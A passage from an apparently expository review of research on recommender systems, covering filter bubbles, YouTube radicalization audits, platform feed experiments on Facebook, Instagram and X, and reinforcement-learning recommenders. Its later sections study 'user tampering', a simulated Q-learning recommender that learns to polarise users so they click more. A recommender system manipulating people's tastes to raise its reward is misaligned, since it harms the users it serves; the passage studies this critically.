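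For liberals, friends made the largest difference. If liberals had seen a random selection of what people shared, about 45% of the political and other serious news would have come from the other side, but only 24% of what their friends shared did. For conservatives, the figures were 40% and 35%. Ranking then made conservatives about 5% less likely to see an opposing story than an agreeable one, and liberals about 8% less likely. Of the stories they saw, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on an opposing one than an agreeable one, and liberals were 6% less likely.

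Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. That was true for conservatives, but ranking had the slightly larger effect on liberals. The two effects also aren't fully separate, because Facebook's ranking learned from people's past clicks, and people could only click on stories the ranking had shown them. The study covered only people who state their politics on Facebook, and they may differ from the majority who don't.

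For *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. The political gap between readers was wider for articles they reached through social networks or search engines than for articles they reached by going directly to news sites. But social networks and search engines also brought people more articles from the side they liked less.

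Social media can move people's average reading further apart while also showing each person more of the other side. For example, two people might each read one newspaper, one slightly left of centre and the other slightly right, and never see the other's paper. On social media, the first might read mostly strongly left-wing articles and a few right-wing ones, while the second does the opposite. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether there is a bubble, depending on whether they measure the gap between readers or readers' contact with the other side. Both effects were limited in the 2013 data because most news reading still came from people visiting the home pages of their favourite, usually mainstream, outlets.

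### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Some people fear that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a path journalists often call a rabbit hole. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three communities, from mildest to most extreme: the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators on contentious subjects; the "alt-lite", which flirted with white nationalism; and the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". By tracking more than 72 million comments, they found that many people who had commented only on the milder channels later commented on alt-right ones.

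They also collected over two million YouTube recommendations. A viewer could easily get from Intellectual Dark Web channels to alt-lite videos by following recommendations, but could reach alt-right content only through recommended channels.

The audit showed people moving towards extreme channels and, separately, some recommendations pointing in that direction, but it did not show that the recommendations caused the movement. The researchers' software collected recommendations without a viewing history, so these recommendations weren't the ones that any particular person saw.

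In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues analyzed records of what a panel of more than 300,000 Americans watched from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. People who watched such videos generally visited similar sites elsewhere on the web, which suggested they were following existing interests.

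In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined browsing data with surveys of 1,181 people. Most of the viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who had already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels, and rarely followed the ones they saw.

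These records can't show what the same person would have watched if she had left every decision to the recommender. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Drawing on the histories of nearly 88,000 real users, they had several bots watch the same videos as a particular user, so that YouTube would treat the bots like that person. One bot then kept watching what the user had watched next, while the others followed simple rules for clicking on recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

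### Why the YouTube studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies measure what is available and others measure what people do. Ribeiro and colleagues show that a path towards extreme channels existed, and the panel studies show that few people took it, so both findings could be true of the same website.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, so the 2020 data that Chen and colleagues used came from a different system than the one that had worried people a few years earlier. But this change can't be the whole explanation, because the panel that Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed mostly covers the period before the announcement and shows no general pull towards the far right either.

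Averages can also hide a small number of badly affected people. If recommendations drew one viewer in ten thousand into extremism, a panel of 300,000 would contain about thirty such viewers, too few to tell a pattern from coincidence easily. On a service with billions of users, the same rate would mean hundreds of thousands of people. The studies give good reason to doubt that recommendations pull typical viewers towards extreme videos, but they provide much weaker evidence about rare cases.

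The 2024 study compared its bots with what real users chose, and those choices were partly a response to years of earlier recommendations. The result shows that the recommender was more moderate than its users at that point, but not how the users' tastes had formed.

### What the exposure studies leave open about taste

Most of these measures would miss a change in taste that didn't make a person's choices narrower. A podcast listener who goes from 80% comedy and 20% politics to 20% comedy and 80% politics has an entropy of 0.50 both times. The change could matter a lot to her, and to a company that earns more from political podcasts, but a study of variety would find no change. A study of exposure could make the opposite mistake and find that the listener who always skipped jazz had developed narrower tastes.

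The fact that users choose what to watch doesn't rule out influence either. Chen and colleagues found that people who watched extremist channels were already resentful, which counts against the idea that recommendations for those channels made them resentful. But someone can subscribe to a channel because of views that other videos helped form years earlier, and in the data her subscription would look like her own choice.

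An experiment can test attitudes more directly by assigning people different recommendations and then asking about their views. Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues did this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos on policy issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. In four experiments with almost 9,000 participants, they altered YouTube's own recommendations to be either balanced or strongly slanted, and found no consistent effect on participants' policy attitudes.

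This is the strongest evidence here against rapid changes in opinion, because the researchers controlled the recommendations and measured both opinions and clicks. However, the participants watched for a short time, on an unfamiliar site, and on issues where many Americans already have firm opinions. Tastes in music, humour or cookery may be easier to change than views on gun control, and a small influence repeated over hundreds of evenings may have effects that one session doesn't. The field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X lasted longer and used people's own accounts, but they also mostly concerned politics.

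## What happened when experiments changed the feeds of real social media users?

The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both services, worked with seventeen outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports Meta's claim that it had no power to restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to judge the project's rigour, praised the studies but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

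The researchers mostly asked about politics. One of their main measures was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Surveys often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. This is an attitude rather than a preference for certain posts, but if feeds can change what people want, they might also change how people feel about politics.

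### The 2020 election experiments

Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

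People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both services and more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two thirds. But the researchers detected no significant change in affective polarization, polarization on issues, knowledge of the election, or whether people said they had voted.

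A finding of "no significant change" is hard to interpret without knowing how small a change the researchers could have detected. The economist Cunningham (2023) criticizes the papers' abstracts for omitting this. He puts the effects on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly one point or less on the thermometer. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Over the previous forty years, affective polarization in the United States had grown by about 1.1 standard deviations.

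A chronological feed also changes many things at once. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* includes the objection that it is not a reasonable alternative, because a service designed around ranking has no other way to limit floods of posts from groups and very active accounts. People who get a chronological feed like it less and leave sooner. It is therefore a poor stand-in for a feed that has no influence on its users.

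Brendan Nyhan and colleagues made a narrower change in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). Over the same three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts, including nonpolitical ones, from friends, groups and Pages that its software predicted would share the participant's politics. Participants saw about a third less from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side did not increase by as much, and much of the replacement came from sources that leaned neither way. According to Iyer, the team found no measurable effect on eight attitudes it had registered in advance, including affective polarization and ideological extremity.

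The Columbia Journalism Review notes that participants in this experiment became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. This might look like a stronger taste for such posts, but ranking alone could produce it. Suppose a user's feed has nine like-minded posts, and her chances of liking them are 1%, 2%, and so on up to 9%, for an average of 5%. If ranking these posts lower means she no longer sees the three she is least likely to like, the average for the other six is 6.5%. She likes a larger share of the like-minded posts she sees, though her tastes haven't changed.

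Other experiments in the project also had little effect on attitudes. When Facebook removed reshared posts from some feeds, people's news knowledge was 0.07 standard deviations lower, but they were no less polarized. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment that removed political ads for six weeks for some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It detected no effects on either service.

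The newest of these papers, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that cut about 70% of people's exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people took part and that none of the ten outcomes changed significantly, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. These sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, so there was little to remove for most participants. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher calls the evidence the most rigorous so far but warns that technology companies may use it to exonerate themselves.

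### Meta changed its algorithm during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed while the experiment comparing it with a chronological feed was running. Meta wanted to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

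Bagchi and colleagues measured the effect in a separate Meta dataset. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in a period that overlaps with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the share in the ordinary ranked feed would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological one, which would remove nearly half of the gap. This estimate probably overstates the problem, because the experiment was almost half over by election day and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

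Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this caveat is not enough, because the control group's feed changed partway through the experiment. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection was temporary. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that Guess and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, whereas platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms. A company that knew outsiders were studying it could make its feed more benign until the study ended.

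The objection applies less to the results about attitudes. Cunningham calculates that the surveys measured affective polarization after an average of about six weeks, close to election day, so the emergency changes had little time to affect the answers. However, he adds that Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content before the experiment began. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was less partisan than usual, and its results may not apply to the ranked feed in other years.

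### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by working without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and "Following", which was then chronological. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

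Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately test the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
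| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on every measure. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is about four times the smallest effect on polarization that the Meta experiments could have detected. Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations to the right, which was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to detect a reversal if switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on.

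Neither switch affected which party people supported or their affective polarization. The shift to the right came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first hundred posts in each feed, and several hundred did. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3%.

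People whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off showed no sign of unfollowing accounts they already followed.

### Why the asymmetry matters

Suppose a woman who follows no political accounts switches to the algorithmic feed. She sees some posts by a campaigner, agrees with them and follows him. When she later switches back to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts. An experiment that began when she switched back would find that removing the algorithm barely changed her views, although the algorithm had already changed them.

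Gauthier and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for the Meta results. Participants in those experiments already used ranked feeds, many of them for years, and the researchers only tested what happened when some of them stopped. Any lasting effect from those years would be present in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. The same problem arises whenever a change in preferences lasts after its cause is removed.

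If this account is right, leaving a platform should have a larger effect than turning off its algorithm, because people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. The evidence is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Cunningham objects that much of that effect came from a question about how often people saw news favourable to their own side, and that the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization. Another experiment randomly chose some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. People who deactivated Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

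The X experiment also never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Long-standing algorithm users kept their follows after switching to the chronological feed, and the researchers inferred from this that new follows last. They could have tested this directly by extending the study by seven weeks and returning half of the people newly switched to the algorithm to the chronological feed.

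The evidence about follows is also limited. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. That seems too few to explain most of the change in opinions, but the posts themselves could have changed opinions even if nobody followed a new account.

Another difficulty is that people chose their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in other ways, such as a desire for control. Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and it was the default. That earlier exposure may have affected them, but their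 opinions still differed from those of long-standing algorithm users.

Even if the follows do last, they may not show a changed preference. X stores the follow list and will keep delivering posts from those accounts after a person has lost interest in them. The woman in the example may also have liked campaigners of this kind all along and never come across one, so the recommender may have found her taste rather than created it, as in the sleep-reminder campaign. Her survey answers are better evidence that something about her changed, but they mix beliefs about events with preferences about policy.

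### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues describe an experiment on X's algorithmic feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that changed only the position of posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, moving them up or down.

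Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* reports that more exposure to these posts increased polarization and less exposure reduced it. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, reducing exposure shifted people's feelings about their political opponents by more than two points on the 0 to 100 thermometer. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of ordinary change. Cunningham's figures are consistent with that comparison, as the gap in warmth between the parties grew from around 25 points in 1978 to around 50 in 2020, or 0.6 points a year.

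Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that the order of a feed can change affective polarization. It seems to conflict with Nyhan and colleagues' null result, but the two experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded friends by a third, which may have removed birthday posts and holiday photos as well as political arguments, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party.

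The platforms also differ in how much political content users see. Cunningham reports that 14% of what the Facebook control group saw in 2020 was political, compared with 5% on Instagram. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of the posts on X were political. The researchers classified posts differently, so the comparison is rough, but the same change to a ranking formula would apply to far more political material on X.

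Joshua Tucker, one of the leaders of the Meta project, and Jenny Allen wrote a commentary on the Piccardi experiment. According to CSMaP's summary of it, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), realistic experiments on a platform's features generally require the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. A browser extension gets around this, but it can't alter the feed in a phone app. For *The Elite Effect* (2026), Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues built a phone app that changed participants' X timelines. The app hid posts by leading politicians from one group, and hid both those posts and posts mentioning the politicians from another. They report that blocking politicians made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share material from low-credibility sources. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

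### Weeks, attitudes and networks

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both found that turning an algorithm off for weeks did not change political attitudes, and neither detected an effect on affective polarization. Turning the algorithm on did change X users' opinions about current events and policy priorities, which people probably hold less firmly than party loyalty. The only reranking experiment that changed affective polarization specifically selected hostile posts to rerank.

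Longer exposure could have much larger effects. Cunningham describes the Meta experiments as reducing one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15% for six weeks. He roughly adjusts for longer exposure, for friends and family using the same platform, and for other differences, and guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times as large as these experiments would measure. That would raise the upper limit from 0.03 standard deviations to between 0.3 and 0.6. If American affective polarization grew at a steady rate of 1.1 standard deviations in forty years, it would take at least eleven years to grow that much. The Meta results are therefore consistent with social media having caused all of the recent growth.

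Cunningham doesn't think social media feeds are the main cause of rising polarization in the United States. Polarization there had been rising for about twenty years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries have social media but have not seen a consistent rise. This evidence comes from outside the experiments, which are too short to settle the question.

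The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Guess and colleagues note that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If ranking makes a man angrier about politics, his sister will read his angry posts and hear his views in person even if her own feed is chronological. The experiment compares her with similar people who have ranked feeds, so it misses any effects of ranking that reach both through other people. Researchers could capture more of these effects by changing the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends and comparing them with others, but they would need a platform's cooperation.

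Political attitudes, like those measured in the experiment with slanted YouTube recommendations, may also be harder to change than tastes in comedy or cookery. None of the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X had participants choose from the same list of posts at the end, so they can't show how much a feed changes people's preference for one kind of post over another.

### What people post

Experiments that change readers' feeds also can't measure how ranking affects the people who post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when ranking rewards some kinds of messages, people who post learn which kinds spread and produce more of them over time, which changes the supply for everybody. The political scientist Munger had already suggested that the effect of audience feedback on people who post is by far the largest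 effect of social media.

Suppose a cookery writer posts nine recipes and one complaint about other cooks each week. The complaint gets three times as many replies as a recipe, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and after some months she posts five recipes and five complaints a week. Her followers then see more complaints whether their feeds are ranked or chronological. An experiment comparing the two groups would find little difference, even though ranking had changed what both groups read.

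Her followers will click on more complaints simply because the feed offers them different posts, just as people clicked on more baking videos once the football videos were gone. After a few years of such feeds, though, some followers may have come to enjoy complaints.

Clementson's article is a commentary, and Munger's claim rests on his own model of supply and demand, so neither measures the size of the effect. A platform could measure it by randomly choosing some writers, showing their posts to all their followers in chronological order, and recording what these writers post over the next year. Outside researchers can't do this with a browser extension, because they would have to change the feed of every follower.

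Platforms also change these incentives for their own reasons. In August 2026, X's former head of product said the company had made predicted replies to friends' posts count fifteen times as much, to reduce the angry material that users saw. The statement, reported in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, was a response to a study that compared posts on X with users' stated values. If Clementson is right, people on X should gradually write fewer provocative posts for strangers as well as see fewer of them. But X seems to have made the change for everybody at once, which would leave no comparison group for testing this.

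## Why would training for long-term engagement reward changing the user?

Companies want people to keep using a service for months, not just click on the next item. Training a recommender for this long-term goal can reward it for changing people's tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item at a time, about either topic A or topic B. She clicks on A items half the time, however many she has seen. Her probability of clicking on a B item starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each B item she sees, until it reaches 0.9. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the recommender shows only A items or only B items.

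| Items shown | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

A myopic recommender, trained only for the next reaction, shows A every time. If training instead counts total clicks over ten items, showing only B is best. Even replacing one B item with an A item lowers the total, to 5.8 clicks. The first three B items get 0.6 fewer clicks than three A items would, but the later ones more than make up the difference, and the user ends up clicking on 90% of B items. Because the total counts only clicks, the recommender would do the same whether B were woodworking or conspiracy theories.

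### Counting future clicks

Engineers usually write problems like this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The state is the situation in which the recommender chooses. Here it is the number of B items the user has seen.
- An action is something the recommender can do, here showing A or showing B.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Showing B adds one to the count, and showing A leaves it unchanged.
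- The reward is the number that training adds up, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the next item, r₁ the reward from the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. Suppose the feed never ends. At γ = 0.5, showing only A is worth 1.0 and showing only B about 0.6. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 5.0 and 6.7. The two are equal when γ is about 0.79, so in this example one number in the training setup determines whether the recommender changes the user.

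Reinforcement learning finds a good policy through experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, the system keeps an estimate for each state and action of the total reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards

reward received + γ × (highest estimate among the actions in the next state)

High click rates late in the sequence therefore raise the estimates for the earlier B items that led to them. Eventually B has the higher estimate even at the start, where showing it loses clicks.

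### The path through the user's opinions

In the two-topic example, the state contains everything that affects the next click. A real recommender has only a record of what it showed and how the user reacted. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends partly on opinions and interests that the record doesn't capture, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call θ.

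The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned in 2019 that treating recommendation as a decision process could lead to manipulation and polarisation. To show how, Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose paper first circulated in 2021, use a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain how to read from such a graph which variables a system can have an incentive to observe or control. The diagram for a recommender contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

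recommendation → record of clicks → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later record of clicks → later reward

The upper path is the intended one, in which the recommender is rewarded for showing something the user already likes. In the lower path, the recommender is rewarded after changing what the user likes. In the two-topic example, showing B now strengthens the user's taste for B, which leads to a click on a later B item. A myopic recommender gets nothing from this path, because it receives its reward before the changed taste can affect a click. It therefore has no incentive to change people, though its recommendations may still do so.

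A path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a more exact criterion. A system that follows its best policy has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its expected reward would change when that variable alone took the value it would have had after a different decision. For example, suppose the recommender shows a first B item, but the user's taste for B stays at 0.2, as it would have if she had seen A. The nine remaining B items then start from 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the expected total falls from 6.2 clicks to 5.5. The recommender therefore has an incentive to change her taste, in the sense that policies that do so score higher, but this does not imply that the software has a motive.

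The definition covers only what the system's own decisions can affect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that a system could not cause. A recommender might get more clicks if its users were in bed with broken legs, but its recommendations can't break their legs, so this possibility doesn't affect which policy training will produce.

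Applying the diagram to a feed requires two further assumptions. The 2020 paper establishes its graphical test for diagrams with a single decision, but a feed makes a new decision for every item. Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the idea to the whole chain. They also assume that recommendations affect opinions, as the arrow between them indicates. *Agent Incentives* shows that two diagrams can imply the same probabilities for every variable but different incentives, in which case only the diagram with the true causes gives the right incentives. A company therefore needs experiments, not just click logs, to learn whether the lower path exists.

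### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" for a recommender influencing people's opinions or tastes as a means to more engagement. (They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function.) They give two definitions:

- User tampering is learnable if the recommender can influence the user's hidden opinions and doing so can increase its expected reward.
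- A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later opinions.

In the two-topic example, a recommender trained on ten-item totals exploits user tampering. If the user's taste for B stayed at 0.2 whatever she saw, the same training would lead it to show A. Now suppose her taste can change, but nobody saw more than two B items during training. The highest click rate on B in the data would be 0.3, and training would give the recommender no reason to show B. Tampering would still be learnable, because a run of ten B items would produce a higher total, but this recommender would not exploit it.

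The definition of exploiting user tampering is very broad and includes behaviour that most people would call good service. Suppose people get tired of cookery after several cookery videos in a row, and a recommender learns to put something else in between. It would have no reason to do this if its recommendations never affected what people felt like watching, so its policy differs from the comparison policy and meets the definition.

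Researchers can only make this comparison directly with simulated users.

### A simulation with thirty political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user thirty political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. A "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing posts. Two right-wing types mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest.

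Posts from the opposing side polarise the simulated users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the result at 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users who see left-wing posts. Centrists' probabilities never change.

The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. With a discount factor of 0.999, the last click counts about 97% as much as the first. The recommender's input is how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked, and it doesn't include the click probabilities or the user's type. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with ordinary Q-learning rather than the neural-network version common in industry, because the ordinary version provably converges to the best policy.

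They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it began with mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and clicks on these helped it identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts. These users rarely clicked on them, but seeing them increased the users' interest in left-wing posts, which the recommender mostly showed in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users instead received posts that matched their starting preferences.

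The recommender also used this strategy on four types of user not included in its training, including an "extremely left" user who clicked on 50% of left-wing posts and 5% of others. Repeatedly retraining the recommender from scratch produced much the same policy.

### How much of the result is built in

The way the simulated users respond lets the recommender get many more clicks by tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that the average polarising factor exceeds 1, so suppose it is always 1.2. If a strong left user sees thirty left-wing posts, the recommender can expect 12 clicks. If it shows four right-wing posts first, it can expect only 0.4 clicks from them, but they raise the probability of a click on a left-wing post from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. The other 26 posts then yield 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9. Given such a large gain and a learning method that converges to the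 best policy, it is unsurprising that the recommender tampered.

The simulation shows that a recommender can learn this strategy from click counts alone and adapt it to each user's leaning. Its success with new types of user is less impressive, because the policy depends only on those counts and so treats a new user like earlier users with a similar pattern of clicks.

Other assumptions also favour tampering. The simulated users never leave, however many posts they see from a side they dislike, and their polarisation never fades. A strongly left-wing user's interest in left-wing posts can nearly double within thirty posts, which a typical user of the Chinese short-video platform in the sleep-reminder study would get through in about eight minutes.

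Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. They based it on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But the experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations and with reranked hostile posts on X found modest effects at most. These experiments measured attitudes rather than click probabilities, so they don't directly contradict the simulation, though they give little reason to expect effects as large as it assumes.

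Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a crude one that chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. It earned a similar reward, which they found worrying because it suggested that Q-learning settled on tampering even though a policy without tampering could do about as well. They acknowledge that the crude recommender may have polarised some users by chance, but this matters more than they suggest. Ten random posts include more than three from the opposing side on average, and with a factor of 1.2, three are enough to raise a probability of 0.4 to 0.69. A better comparison would be a recommender that showed this user no right-wing posts, which by the calculation above would get about 12 clicks.

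Training for long-term engagement can also improve recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) simulated users who stayed longer when they got better material. On a scale where higher is better, a myopic recommender chose documents with an average quality of −0.54, while the best long-horizon one reached −0.31 and got 5% more engagement. Long-horizon training had this effect because the simulated users rewarded quality, whereas it led to polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation because the users there rewarded that. So the case for worrying about long-horizon training depends heavily on how real people respond.

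### Do deployed recommenders look this far ahead?

Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders mostly predicted a user's immediate response. X's published formula still works largely this way, but several companies have tried to make their recommenders account for later behaviour.

YouTube has published two such attempts. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained with REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward covered the next 4 to 10 hours. The model was one of many sources of candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked. Improving how it chose several videos at once increased viewing time by 0.85%, but the models in the test and control groups used the same reward, so the gain doesn't show that looking ahead helped.

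Ie and colleagues changed the ranking on YouTube's homepage for a small share of users. The new ranking used an estimate of engagement over several visits, up to an undisclosed number of days, instead of the predicted engagement with the next video. During the three-week test, these users spent more time engaging with videos per session than the control group.

*Horizon* (2018) describes a platform that Facebook used to apply reinforcement learning to narrower decisions, such as sending notifications and adjusting the quality of 360-degree video. Notifications could get people into the habit of opening the app without changing what they like to see there.

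Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has targeted retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, since at least 2023. That year, Qingpeng Cai and colleagues published *Reinforcing user retention in a billion scale short video recommender system*. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a newer system that estimates the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a video creator. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, it increased average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. According to the paper, a 0.02% gain in retention means millions of additional active users.

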